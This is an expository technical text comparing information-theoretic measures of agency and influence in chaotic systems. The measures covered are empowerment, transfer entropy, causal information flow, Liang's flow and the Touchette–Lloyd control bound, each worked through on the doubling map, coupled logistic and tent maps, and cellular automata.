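Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, handle this with a *context*, which is any information about the situation that the agent's coming actions cannot affect. *Context-free* empowerment mixes all starting situations into a single channel. *Contextual* empowerment calculates a capacity for each context c and averages the results:

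E(context) = Σ p(c) · E(c)

A context cannot lower the score, because the agent can ignore it. At step 20 of the doubling map, contextual empowerment with x₀ as the context is 10 bits and context-free empowerment is zero, the largest gap a ten-digit reading allows. Klyubin and his co-authors distinguish "objective" contexts, which use the true state of the world, from "subjective" ones, which use only the agent's own history of actions and sensor readings.

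The researchers tested a subjective context on a Sony AIBO robot dog that lay on a desk, tilted its head at random every two seconds and measured the distance ahead with an infrared sensor. For part of the time, a book stood in front of it, which changed how tilting affected the reading. They evolved automata with two internal states, which received the robot's actions and readings but no direct information about the book. When knowing about the book raised empowerment substantially, the best automata tended to achieve nearly the same increase, so the robot could recover the relevant context from its own experience. But it needed only one bit of context, which stayed the same for a hundred actions or more. In the doubling map, by contrast, the agent needs 21 binary digits of x₀ at step 20 before it gains its first bit.

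Klyubin and colleagues also tested an agent pushing a cart with a pole balanced on top, a system sensitive to small differences in its starting state. Because of this sensitivity, they calculated empowerment by replacing each exact state with a cluster of 625 nearby states, none more than 0.002 away in any variable. With this small uncertainty, the pole remained controllable over the test's ten actions if it started close enough to upright. The doubling map over 20 steps tolerates far less uncertainty about the starting state.

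*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) calculates empowerment for a state paired with the agent's belief, so two agents in the same situation can have different scores if they hold different beliefs about what they cannot see. This seems the right choice for a chaotic system, since an agent with no idea of x₀ would score zero and an agent with a precise measurement would score higher.

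### What the sensor can tell apart

The score cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of different readings the sensor can give. Klyubin and colleagues sorted the angle of their pole into 101 bins, so no agent in that test could score more than log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits.

In the doubling map, the resolution also determines when the score starts to rise. If the observer can tell only the left half of the interval from the right half, the agent's score from x₀ = 0.3 is zero until step 19 and one bit after that. With ten digits, the score starts to rise at step 10. With a perfect sensor and no noise, the score would be unlimited from the start, and chaos would add nothing to it, because the dynamics only move information about the kick that was already there into digits the sensor can read.

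Because observation noise sets the resolution, Tiomkin and colleagues consider it essential to include it when comparing the empowerment of different states.

The choice of sensor can also affect which conditions look most empowering. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, studied the Ising model, a grid of atoms whose magnetic spins point up or down and tend to align with their four neighbours. They treated each atom as an agent that can flip its spin or leave it alone, with a sensor that reads the atom's energy, which depends on how many neighbours have the same spin. The atom's one-step empowerment is zero if two neighbours point up and two point down, because flipping leaves the energy unchanged, and one bit in every other arrangement.

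The coupling strength J sets how strongly the spins tend to align. Near J = 0.44 the grid is at its critical point, where it responds most strongly to small influences. But in Chen and Prokopenko's simulations of a 50 × 50 grid, average empowerment was highest at much stronger coupling, where nearly all the spins point the same way and neighbours are almost never split evenly. The average is 0.625 bits when coupling is very weak, because the neighbours are then nearly independent and split evenly in 6 of their 16 arrangements. It approaches one bit at strong coupling.

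So the sensitivity of a whole system does not determine the empowerment of its parts. But this measure covers only one step and the atom's own energy, so it does not show whether a flip spreads through the grid. At strong coupling, the atom would probably flip back immediately.

The exclusive-or pattern appears here too. The energy reading changes sign whenever there is a flip and otherwise stays the same. When coupling is very weak, positive and negative readings are about equally common, so an observer who doesn't know the previous reading learns almost nothing about what the atom did. Context-free empowerment is then close to zero, while the contextual average is 0.625 bits.

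### When growth depends on size

The doubling map enlarges all small disturbances at the same rate, but many systems do not. The *finite-size Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast a disturbance of a particular size δ grows. Researchers choose a growth factor r, such as 2, measure the average time ⟨τ(δ)⟩ that a disturbance of size δ takes to reach size rδ, and calculate

λ(δ) = log₂ r / ⟨τ(δ)⟩

For very small δ this is the ordinary Lyapunov exponent. In the doubling map it stays at one bit per step until the disturbance is nearly as large as the interval allows.

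Turbulent air and water behave differently. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) used a simplified model of turbulence in which each variable represents the flow's velocity at one length scale. The smallest disturbances grew at a constant, very fast rate. Above a certain size, the growth rate fell in proportion to 1/δ², where δ is the size of the disturbance, so a disturbance twice as large grew a quarter as fast.

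For a wind of 10 metres per second with eddies a kilometre across, their estimates imply that velocity disturbances below about 6 centimetres per second grow at roughly 450 bits per second, while a disturbance of 1 metre per second grows at only about 1.4. Extending the linear formula for empowerment at the faster rate would soon overstate the agent's influence enormously.

The 1/δ² law also limits how much shrinking a disturbance can delay its effect. Each doubling of the disturbance takes four times as long as the one before, so all the earlier doublings together take only a third as long as the last. In strong turbulence, halving an already small disturbance therefore hardly delays its large-scale effect, whereas in the doubling map halving a kick always delays its effect by one step.

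Chaos amplifies the effects of tiny actions, but it also amplifies tiny noise. Valadão and colleagues ran pairs of simulations from identical starting states, with different random thermal noise, the jostling caused by moving molecules. At the smallest scales, the noise dominated the difference between the two runs. The difference then grew like that from any other small disturbance, and reached the largest scales in about the time a large eddy takes to turn over. Even an agent that knew the starting state of the air perfectly would still face this process noise.

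They also studied the flap of an actual butterfly's wings, which they represented as a disturbance confined to scales where viscosity damps the flow. The disturbance shrank at first, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, and began to grow only later. With thermal noise included, it could shrink until it was indistinguishable from the noise. They conclude that a butterfly could in theory change the weather, as long as deterministic equations hold.

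Their model has no positions in space, so it cannot represent a flap at one particular place. It is also unclear whether a butterfly's flap belongs at such small scales. In the windy example, viscosity takes over at a length of about 0.2 millimetres by their formula, far smaller than a wing.

### Letting the agent react

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, argue that ordinary, open-loop empowerment underrates an agent that can correct for noise on the way. They replace fixed sequences with policies, which choose each action in the light of everything observed so far. *Process empowerment* is the largest information that any set of policies can achieve between the final observation and the whole preceding history of actions and observations:

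E = max over policies of I(final observation; earlier observations and actions | starting state)

Without noise, process empowerment equals ordinary empowerment, because the agent can predict everything it will observe. In the main test, an agent on a grid had to cross a narrow bridge, three steps long, to reach a much larger area. At each step, wind could push the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and falling off the bridge ended its influence permanently. Ordinary empowerment dropped towards the middle of the bridge, so an agent following it would have stayed where it was. Process empowerment rose steadily along the bridge. More wind lowered both scores but widened the gap between them.

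Process empowerment has a serious drawback in a chaotic system, because it counts amplified noise in the agent's favour. Take the model zₖ₊₁ = 2zₖ + wₖ again, and give the agent perfect sensors but no means of acting at all. Given only the starting state, the variance of zₙ is N(4ⁿ − 1)/3. Given the position one step earlier, it is only N. The earlier observations therefore carry

½ log₂[(4ⁿ − 1)/3] ≈ n − 0.8 bits

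about the final one. After ten steps, the agent's process empowerment is 9.2 bits, and it keeps growing by one bit per step, although the agent cannot do anything.

Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of process noise. They suggest isolating the agent's effect by dropping the intermediate observations from the logarithm in the formula, but keep them because this suits their algorithm. Dropping them would give the powerless agent a score of zero. But if that meant measuring the information between the actions and the final state, an agent with a uselessly weak actuator could still score highly. It could use its tiny actions to record what it had just observed, so that they predicted the final state without causing it.

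James Massey's *directed information* avoids this by counting only what the actions so far add to the prediction of each new observation, beyond what earlier observations already reveal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses it to define empowerment for a person who can see the state while acting alongside a robot. This version is never lower than ordinary empowerment, because the policies it considers include fixed action sequences.

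In the doubling model, an agent that adds an action of variance Q at every step gains

½ log₂(1 + Q/N) bits per step

by this measure. The factor of 2 by which the system stretches does not appear in the result. An observer who knows the last position exactly can double it and subtract it from the new one, which leaves only the latest action and the latest noise. The total still grows with time, but only because the agent keeps acting, and it would grow just as fast in a system with no chaos at all.

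## What do transfer entropy and causal information flow report?

Directed information and empowerment both concern an agent whose actions are known. Often a researcher has only two recordings, such as the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient, and wants to know whether one process affects the other. The usual measure is transfer entropy, which compares predictions of one process made with and without the other's past. Causal information flow compares the results of experiments in which the researcher sets one process and observes the other. On a chaotic system the two measures can disagree completely, and both can rank an agent that kicks the system at random above a controller that holds it still.

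### Transfer entropy

Two clocks that keep the same time predict each other perfectly, although neither affects the other. So mutual information between one process now and another a moment later does not establish influence. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, gave the source credit only for improving a prediction that already uses the target's own past:

T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | past of Y and past of X)

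The transfer entropy between the clocks is zero because each clock's past already predicts its next reading. The analyst chooses how many past values to include. Schreiber's chaotic examples used only the latest value of each process.

In those examples, 100 chaotic maps formed a ring, and each map felt only its neighbour on one side:

xᵐₙ₊₁ = f(ε · xᵐ⁻¹ₙ + (1 − ε) · xᵐₙ)

Here m numbers the maps, n counts the steps, and ε is the coupling strength. The first choice of f was the tent map, which doubles positions below one half and folds the rest back. Its Lyapunov exponent is one bit per step, the same as that of the closely related doubling map. Schreiber recorded only which half of the interval each map was in, over ten runs of 100,000 steps. The delayed mutual information between neighbours was zero in both directions, so it did not detect the coupling. Transfer entropy was also zero against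 the direction of the coupling, but along it was about 0.86 ε² bits per step, or 0.002 bits per step at ε = 0.05.

A second ring used the map f(x) = 2 − x² and a wide range of couplings. Near ε = 0.18 the maps stopped behaving chaotically and alternated between two states. Neighbours then shared one bit of mutual information, but transfer entropy was correctly zero because they were producing and exchanging no new information. Near 0.82 every map came to rest, and both measures were zero. Transfer entropy in the direction opposite to the coupling was consistent with zero throughout, while delayed mutual information was often positive in both directions.

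Schreiber also applied transfer entropy to heart and breathing rates from a sleeping patient with apnea, and found a stronger transfer from heart rate to breathing than from breathing to heart rate. He noted that some external trigger could have been driving both; transfer entropy cannot rule out an unrecorded common cause.

### Synchronized maps

The score can also vanish when the influence is strongest. Sun and Bollt (2015), in *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings*, coupled two logistic maps, f(x) = 4x(1 − x), which again have a Lyapunov exponent of one bit per step. When only one map drove the other, the follower obeyed

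yₜ₊₁ = (1 − ε) · f(yₜ) + ε · f(xₜ)

When one map drove the other, transfer entropy was positive from driver to follower and zero in reverse for couplings below 0.5. Above 0.5, the maps synchronized and transfer entropy was zero in both directions. When each map drove the other, they synchronized for couplings between 0.25 and 0.75.

These thresholds follow from the Lyapunov exponent. Without coupling, a small gap between the maps would double at each step on average. One-way coupling scales the follower's own motion by 1 − ε, so the gap changes by a factor of 2(1 − ε), which is less than 1 when ε exceeds 0.5. With coupling in both directions, the factor is 2|1 − 2ε|, which is less than 1 only when ε is between 0.25 and 0.75.

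Once the maps agree, the follower's own past predicts its next value as well as the driver's past does, so the driver's past adds nothing to the prediction. But the driver still matters, because cutting the link would let any tiny difference between the maps keep doubling until their positions were unrelated.

Other methods of analysing recordings have the same limit. *Causality studied in reconstructed state space* (Krakovská, Jakubík and colleagues, 2016) tested three methods that check whether similar states of one system go with similar states of another, using nine pairs of chaotic systems coupled in one direction. For two identical Hénon maps, a standard two-variable chaotic system, the methods identified the driver up to a coupling of about 0.7, where the maps synchronized. Beyond that point, each map predicts the other equally well. An experimenter could still identify the driver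 by disturbing each map in turn, because only a disturbance to the driver would affect the other map.

Transfer entropy can also be positive where there is no direct influence. Sun and Bollt connected three logistic maps in a chain, Z → Y → X, and found positive transfer entropy from Z to X, because Z affects X through Y. They proposed *causation entropy*, which lets the analyst choose a set S of processes whose present state the prediction already uses:

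C(Q→P | S) = H(Pₜ₊₁ | Sₜ) − H(Pₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Qₜ)

With both X and Y in S, the score from Z to X fell to about zero.

In another of Sun and Bollt's networks, Z had no direct or indirect influence on X, but transfer entropy from Z to X was positive. The coupling was so strong that each map's next state depended almost entirely on its neighbours. X and Y drove each other, so X's next state depended on its own state two steps earlier. Z had received a signal from that earlier state, so it carried information about it. They used only one past value of X, and a longer history would probably have removed much of this spurious transfer entropy. Causation entropy removed it by conditioning on Y.

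### The exclusive-or objection

Even when every relevant process has been recorded, it can be unclear which one a bit of information came from. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) illustrate this in *Information Flows?* with two binary series. Series X is a sequence of fair coin tosses. Each new value of Y is the exclusive-or of the previous values of X and Y, so Y keeps its value when the previous X was 0 and changes when it was 1.

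Transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit per step, which is all the information in Y's new value. Yet neither X's past nor Y's past predicts anything about that value on its own. An analyst who conditioned on X's past first would find that Y's past supplies the bit. James and colleagues conclude that the bit comes from both series together and that transfer entropy wrongly assigns it to X.

They then let two series of coin tosses, X and Y, determine a third, Z, by exclusive-or. Transfer entropy from either series to Z is zero, so it does not detect the influence. Causation entropy is one bit from X and one bit from Y, although each new value of Z contains only one bit. They argue that conditioning on a variable removes information that two sources share but adds information that only the two together provide, so it is a mistake to think that conditioning subtracts the variable's contribution.

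Schreiber's tent maps are a weak version of the same example. He found that coupling made a map more likely to land in the left half if it and its neighbour had been in the same half, and in the right half if they had been in different halves, which is a noisy exclusive-or. Delayed mutual information missed the coupling because the neighbour's position was informative only in combination with the map's own. The argument of James and colleagues therefore implies that no information flowed from the neighbour alone, even though this experiment was the first to show the advantage of transfer entropy.

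They accept transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series improves the prediction of another, but object to the interpretation. In their example, X still influences Y, since changing a value of X would change every later value of Y. An agent that controlled X could even choose Y's next value, but only if it knew Y's current value.

As an alternative, James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2018), in *Modes of Information Flow*, separate what the source predicts in its own right (*intrinsic* flow) from what the target's past predicts equally well (*shared*) and what only the two pasts together predict (*synergistic*). Delayed mutual information contains the intrinsic and shared parts, and transfer entropy the intrinsic and synergistic parts. They identify intrinsic flow with the rate at which the source and the target could agree on a secret key while someone who knows the target's past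 listens in. This rate is hard to compute, so they use an upper bound:

I(X;Y↓Z) = minimum over Z̄ of I(X;Y|Z̄)

X is the source's past, Y is the target's next value, Z is the target's past, and Z̄ is any scrambled version of Z. Scrambling Z completely gives the ordinary mutual information between X and Y. This is zero in the exclusive-or example, so all of the transfer there is synergistic.

They applied this to two tent maps of slope 1.75, one driving the other. Intrinsic flow peaked at a coupling ε of about 0.33, and there was also moderate synergistic flow at most weaker couplings. Above about 0.43 the maps synchronized, and all the flow was shared. This threshold again follows from the stretching, since 1.75(1 − ε) is less than 1 when ε exceeds 0.43.

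### A flow derived from the dynamics

Liang (2015), in *Information flow and causality as rigorous notions ab initio*, starts from the equations of motion. The entropy of a coordinate y generally changes from step to step. Liang calculates this change twice, once for the full system and once with another coordinate, x, frozen as a constant during the step. The difference is the flow from x to y:

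T(x→y) = ΔH(y) − ΔH(y with x frozen)

If the rule for y does not contain x, freezing x makes no difference, and Liang proves that the flow from x to y is exactly zero. Sun and Bollt use example networks to show that transfer entropy can be nonzero in the same case.

Two of Liang's examples contain the doubling map. One is the baker's transformation, which acts on a square. The horizontal coordinate x follows the doubling map, while the vertical coordinate y halves and gains ½ if x was in the right half. In binary, the digit that x drops becomes the first digit of y. Liang proves that the flow from y to x is zero and the flow from x to y is positive. For points spread evenly over the square, Liang's formula gives a flow from x to y of one bit per step, which corresponds to the digit that y receives from x.

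In the Kaplan–Yorke map, x again follows the doubling map, and y becomes 0.2y + cos(4πx). The flow from y to x is again zero. With x frozen, y would shrink to a fifth of its range at each step and lose log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of entropy. In the long run the entropy of y stays constant, so the flow from x to y must be 2.32 bits per step. (The paper's printed formula for this flow omits a logarithm, so this value is derived from Liang's theorem about frozen coordinates.) The doubling map generates only one new bit per step. Liang's flow can exceed the amount of new information the source generates because it measures how much one coordinate changes another's uncertainty.

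Dmitry Smirnov derives transfer entropy, Liang's flow (in a version developed with Richard Kleeman) and the causal information flow of Ay and Polani as members of one family of 11 measures. The derivation is for random processes whose future depends only on their present state.

### Causal information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, define influence by intervention, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a causal network, arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The probability of any complete outcome is a product with one factor for each variable, which gives its probability given its direct causes. For a kick u to the doubling map from a starting point x₀, followed by a reading y, the product is

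p(x₀) · p(u|x₀) · p(y|x₀,u)

The middle factor describes how the agent chooses its kick. Setting the kick by hand, written do(u), deletes that factor and leaves the others alone. The probability of a reading is then

p(y|do(u)) = Σ p(x₀) · p(y|x₀,u), summed over x₀

Observing the same kick gives a different answer if the agent responds to x₀:

p(y|u) = Σ p(x₀|u) · p(y|x₀,u), summed over x₀

The steering agent with a fixed target shows how large the difference can be. The system is in the target cell at step 20 whatever kick an observer sees the agent deliver at time 0. But if an experimenter delivered the same kick without regard to x₀, the system would be equally likely to end up in any cell. According to *Directed Information* (2026), the average gap between observing and imposing a sequence of inputs equals the information that flows back from the outputs to the inputs.

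*Causal information flow* from A to B is a mutual information calculated with imposed values. The experimenter may also impose a third set of variables, S:

I(A→B|do(S)) = Σ p(s) · p(a|do(s)) · p(b|do(a,s)) · log₂ [ p(b|do(a,s)) / p*(b|s) ]

The sum runs over all values of s, a and b. The term p*(b|s) is the average of p(b|do(a′,s)) over the values a′ that A would normally take once S is set. The formula therefore compares the outcome of one imposed action with the average outcome of the agent's usual actions. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes A as "randomized" while S stays at its imposed value.

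In an example from Ay and Polani, two processes always have opposite values, 0 and 1, and swap them at every step. Each process might copy the other's last value, or it might invert its own and ignore the other. Both mechanisms produce identical recordings, so no measure calculated from the recordings alone can distinguish them, and transfer entropy is zero in both cases. With the target's own past imposed, causal information flow is one bit if the processes copy each other and zero if each inverts its own value.

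Causal information flow depends on how the agent actually behaves, whereas empowerment maximizes over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An idle agent can therefore have 10 bits of empowerment and no causal information flow. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) describe mutual information as factual influence and channel capacity as potential influence in *Quantifying causal influences*. They prefer the factual kind for studying data, because capacity can depend on actions that rarely or never occur.

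Ay later questioned this approach in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) because an intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how far the result describes the flow in an undisturbed system. This matters a great deal for a feedback controller, because its actions normally depend on the state and the intervention removes that dependence.

### Both measures on a cellular automaton

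*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) compares the two measures on cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1 and update together by a fixed rule. Under the rule the paper examines, rule 54, a cell changes its value if at least one of its two neighbours is 1. A regular background pattern soon forms, and small structures called gliders travel across it and collide.

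They measured the influence of each cell on its right-hand neighbour one step later.

| Measure | Average in bits |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, 16 past states of the target | 0.080 |
| The same, with the target's other neighbour included | 0.193 |
| Transfer entropy, 1 past state of the target, other neighbour included | 0.521 |
| Causal information flow | 0.523 |

Including the other neighbour more than doubles the first score because conditioning here adds more than it removes. James and colleagues describe this effect.

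Maps of the local values, calculated for each cell and time, show where the measures differ. In the background, every cell repeats a cycle of at most four steps. Its own past predicts its next value almost perfectly, so transfer entropy with a long history is close to zero. But no cell could produce a four-step cycle alone. The cells maintain the pattern through their effects on each other, and changing one would change its neighbours, so causal information flow is strong there. It is about as strong in the gliders, because the same rule operates everywhere. Transfer entropy is much higher in the gliders than in the background, with local values of up to 9 bits, because a cell's own past does not predict a glider's arrival.

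Lizier and Prokopenko recommend causal information flow for finding out what affects what, and transfer entropy, computed with a long history, for studying how the system processes information. They also warn against applying transfer entropy to cells that cannot be causes. Transfer entropy was positive across two cells in one step, even though the rule doesn't allow influence to travel that fast, while causal information flow was zero.

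The table also suggests that researchers who cannot intervene can use transfer entropy to approximate causal information flow. With a history of one step and all the other direct causes included, transfer entropy came within 0.002 bits of it. This approximation needs recordings that cover the important combinations of causes. Some combinations never occurred even in this simple automaton, so Lizier and Prokopenko had to calculate causal information flow from the rule itself for some of their tests.

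### Random kicks to the doubling map

For the doubling map, whether transfer entropy detects random kicks depends almost entirely on how precisely the position is recorded. Suppose the random agent now tosses a fair coin before every doubling and, on heads, flips the 21st binary digit of the position. This moves the position up or down by 2⁻²¹, about half a millionth. After 20 doublings the shift has grown to half the interval, so each toss eventually has a large effect on the position.

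If x₀ is equally likely to be anywhere, a record of the first ten digits still contains no information about the tosses. Each digit passes through the 21st place once, where a toss acts on it, and enters the record 11 steps later. The digit was random and unrecorded before the toss, so it masks the toss as the key of a one-time pad masks a message. Transfer entropy from the tosses to this record is therefore exactly zero at every lag, however much history the analyst includes.

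With an exact record, the transfer entropy is one bit per step, the full entropy of a coin toss. The old position predicts everything about the new one except whether the coin has flipped a digit, and the toss supplies that. The transfer entropy jumps from zero to one bit when the record grows from 20 digits to 21. If the agent could choose from a continuous range of kicks, the transfer entropy to an exact record would be infinite. Schreiber noted the same problem for any deterministic coupling between continuous variables.

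The kicks used earlier, which add between 0 and 2⁻²⁰ to the position, give nearly the same result. Such a kick occasionally pushes the position across the edge of a cell, so transfer entropy to the ten-digit record is slightly above zero. It is about 0.0001 bits per step when computed from the latest reading and the latest kick.

Causal information flow similarly depends on how the experimenter treats the starting point. The scores below are in bits, for a single kick at time 0 and a ten-digit reading at step 20.

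| Agent | Empowerment, x₀ known | Causal flow, x₀ averaged over | Causal flow, x₀ imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Steering, fixed target | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering, new random target each time | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Averaging over x₀ makes every score zero, just as it makes context-free empowerment zero. With x₀ imposed, the random agent scores 10 bits because its kick alone determines the final cell. The steering agent with a fixed target scores zero because it always delivers the same kick from a given start.

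Giving the steering agent a new target each time restores its 10 bits, the same as the random agent's. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could impose the target instead of the kick and average over x₀. The flow from the target to the reading is then 10 bits for the steering agent, which moves the system to the target, and zero for the random agent, which ignores the target.

### A controller that scores zero

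The fixed-target result is more troubling for an agent that has to act continually. Near position 0, the doubling map behaves like the linear model used earlier, here with an action a at every step:

zₖ₊₁ = 2zₖ + aₖ + wₖ

The random disturbances w have variance N. A perfect stabilizer measures the displacement z exactly and sets aₖ = −2zₖ. This cancels everything except the latest disturbance, so zₖ₊₁ = wₖ, and the system stays close to 0 indefinitely. The stabilizer's actions have variance 4N. With a random kicker whose actions have the same variance, the displacement roughly doubles at every step until the system leaves the area.

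Transfer entropy from the random kicker's actions to the exact state is

½ log₂(1 + 4N/N) = 1.16 bits per step

Transfer entropy is zero for the stabilizer, because an observer who knows the current displacement can already work out the action and learns nothing more by seeing it. More generally, transfer entropy from the latest action to the next state cannot exceed the action's entropy given the past states. Random kicks keep all of their entropy under this conditioning, while the actions of a controller that follows a fixed rule have none left. With a coarser record, the stabilizer's transfer entropy would still be zero, because the next displacement is a new disturbance that cannot be predicted from the past.

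Intervening does not by itself solve the problem, because causal information flow is the same as transfer entropy for both agents if the experimenter imposes the current displacement. Janzing and colleagues criticize Ay and Polani's measure with a very similar example, in which one input of an exclusive-or gate copies the other, so the output is always 0. The causal information flow from the copy is zero when the experimenter imposes the original input, even though the output would vary if someone cut the copy's connection.

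They propose to measure the strength of a connection by cutting it and feeding the loose end random values, drawn from the source's usual distribution but independent of everything else. The *causal strength* of the connection is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of the system's behaviour with and without it. This divergence measures, in bits, how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the stabilizer, cutting the connection replaces its corrections with random kicks of the same size, so the next displacement has mean 2z and variance 5N instead of mean 0 and variance N. The average divergence is ½ log₂ 5, again 1.16 bits.

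The same two agents get very different scores from the various measures, in bits per step.

| Measure | Random kicker | Stabilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy to the exact state | 1.16 | 0 |
| Causal information flow, current state imposed | 1.16 | 0 |
| Causal information flow, current state averaged over | falls to 0 | 0.42 |
| Causal strength, as Janzing and colleagues define it | 1.16 | 1.16 |
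| Liang's information flow | falls to 0 | −1.16 |

Averaging over the current state reverses the ranking. The random kicker lets the displacement spread so widely that one more kick soon makes no detectable difference. The stabilizer keeps the displacement within a narrow range, where an imposed action would be easy to detect. But this version of the measure was zero for the steering agent when the agent could start anywhere, so control does not reliably produce a high value.

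Liang's measure can be positive or negative. If the stabilizer's action were frozen, the variance of the displacement would rise from N to 5N in one step. The action prevents this, which removes 1.16 bits of uncertainty, so the flow is negative. The random kicker's flow is positive because its actions add uncertainty.

Transfer entropy even increases when a stabilizer's sensor gets worse. If its readings of z have a random error of variance R, the stabilizer passes that error on to the system, and the variance of the displacement rises to N + 4R. The transfer entropy rises from zero to ½ log₂(1 + 4R/N) because the observer can't predict the stabilizer's mistakes. When the sensor error is as large as the disturbances (R = N), the transfer entropy is 1.16 bits, the same as for the random kicker.

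## What does it take to steer a chaotic system?

The information that flows from a system to an agent limits how well the agent can steer it. Transfer entropy from the agent's actions to the system measures only the opposite flow. Touchette and Lloyd (2000) proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit a controller has about a system's state lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than the best action chosen without observing the state.

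### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Let X be the state before the controller acts, C the action it takes, and X′ the state afterwards. The entropy removed is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), which is negative if the uncertainty grows. An open-loop controller picks C without any information about X, so I(X;C) = 0. For a closed-loop controller, the theorem states that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open, max) + I(X;C)

Here ΔH(open, max) is the most entropy that any fixed action can remove, starting from any distribution of states.

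Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a short proof. Once a controller has measured the state and settled on an action c, it is in the position of a blind controller facing a narrower range of states, those that lead it to choose c. It can't remove more entropy from that range than a blind action could, so

H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH(open, max)

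Averaging over the actions gives the same inequality with C in place of c. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). Therefore

H(X′) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH(open, max)

Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information I(X;C).

The simplest example is a single bit that the controller can either leave alone or flip. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a controller that can't observe it can't change those odds. A controller that observes the bit can always set it to 0, which removes one bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong 11 per cent of the time, the final bit is also wrong 11 per cent of the time. The controller then removes about 0.5 bits of entropy, which is exactly the amount of information its sensor provides about the initial bit.

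Some controllers waste part of their information. Suppose the state and the sensor's error are both Gaussian with the same variance. Subtracting the whole reading from the state leaves only the sensor's error, so the uncertainty is as large as before. Subtracting half the reading halves the variance, which removes half a bit of uncertainty, the most this reading allows.

Touchette and Lloyd also prove that a blind controller gains nothing by randomizing, because some fixed action always does at least as well. In the doubling map, if the starting state is known, the reading at step 20 is certain when the agent stays idle. Acting at random adds 10 bits of uncertainty, and these same 10 bits count towards the agent's empowerment.

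A controller must remove entropy to steer a system, but this is not enough, because the controller could reliably put the system in the wrong place. Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022) report in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* that later work extended the theorem from entropy to a wider class of cost functions, and that most applications have been to systems with few variables.

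### Holding a chaotic system in an interval

Touchette and Lloyd applied their theorem to the logistic map, x → r·x·(1 − x), with a controller that can make small changes to r. They considered a region where every permitted value of r pushes nearby states apart. If the state is equally likely to be anywhere in a small interval of width ε, one step stretches that interval by a factor of 2^λ on average, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The uncertainty therefore grows by λ bits whatever a blind controller does. They write that such a controller "merely acts as a perturbation to the system".

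To keep the state within the interval, the controller has to measure it. Suppose it divides the interval into m equal parts and uses log₂ m bits to identify the part that contains the state. The next step stretches that part to a width of 2^λ · ε/m, which fits back into the interval only if m is at least 2^λ. The controller therefore needs at least λ bits per step and must locate the state to within ε · 2^−λ, which is half the width of the interval when λ is one bit per step.

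On the doubling map, the agent can hold the position near 0 with the actuator it already has, if it may now kick before every doubling. Suppose the position is at most 2⁻¹⁹ below 0, which on the wrapped interval means just below 1. If it is more than 2⁻²⁰ below 0, the agent kicks it up by the full 2⁻²⁰. Otherwise the agent does nothing. The position is then at most 2⁻²⁰ below 0, and doubling brings it back to at most 2⁻¹⁹ below. One yes-or-no measurement per step is therefore enough to keep the system within two millionths of 0 indefinitely. Without measurements, the range of possible positions would fill the whole interval after 19 steps.

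Touchette and Lloyd also steered about 10,000 simulated trajectories of the logistic map to each of four target points, where the Lyapunov exponents ranged from 0.25 to 0.79 bits per step. The controller held the state in an interval only slightly wider than the theoretical minimum when its sensor sorted positions into cells. It did considerably worse when the sensor had Gaussian errors, because it relied too heavily on its readings.

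Holding the logistic map at a point is also harder than its average exponent suggests. At r = 3.7825 the average exponent is 0.59 bits per step, so differences grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average. But the slope of the map at the target is 2 − r, so differences there grow by a factor of 1.78, and holding the state there requires 0.83 bits per step. The doubling map does not have this discrepancy because its slope is the same everywhere.

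### Small corrections and early pushes

The controller in these simulations used a method that Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published in 1990. A chaotic system usually contains many unstable periodic orbits, cycles that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. One in the doubling map is 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6. As Dubé and Després explain, a chaotic trajectory sooner or later passes close to any of these orbits. The controller waits until the system is near one, then keeps it there with small changes to a parameter p.

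Close to the orbit, the deviation δx follows an approximately linear rule:

δxₙ₊₁ ≈ U · δxₙ + V · δpₙ

U is the slope of the map with respect to the state, and V its slope with respect to the parameter. Setting the next deviation to zero gives the correction:

δpₙ = −(U/V) · δxₙ

For the logistic map at r = 3.8, the point that maps to itself is 0.737, where U is −1.8 and V is 0.194. Correcting a deviation of 0.0001 therefore requires changing r by about 0.0009, or 0.02 per cent. Dubé and Després held the map on cycles of length 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 in turn, for 2,000 steps each, by changing r by at most 0.1 per cent.

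In two dimensions, an unstable orbit typically attracts the system along one direction and repels it along another, like a ball on a saddle. The controller only has to place the next point on the attracting direction, and the system then approaches the orbit by itself. Dubé and Després controlled the Hénon map this way for 10,000 steps per cycle.

The method achieves the lasting stability that Dyson thought impossible by selecting an orbit that the system already has. Its corrections can be small because the deviations are small. Holding the system on that orbit does not use the amplification of small pushes.

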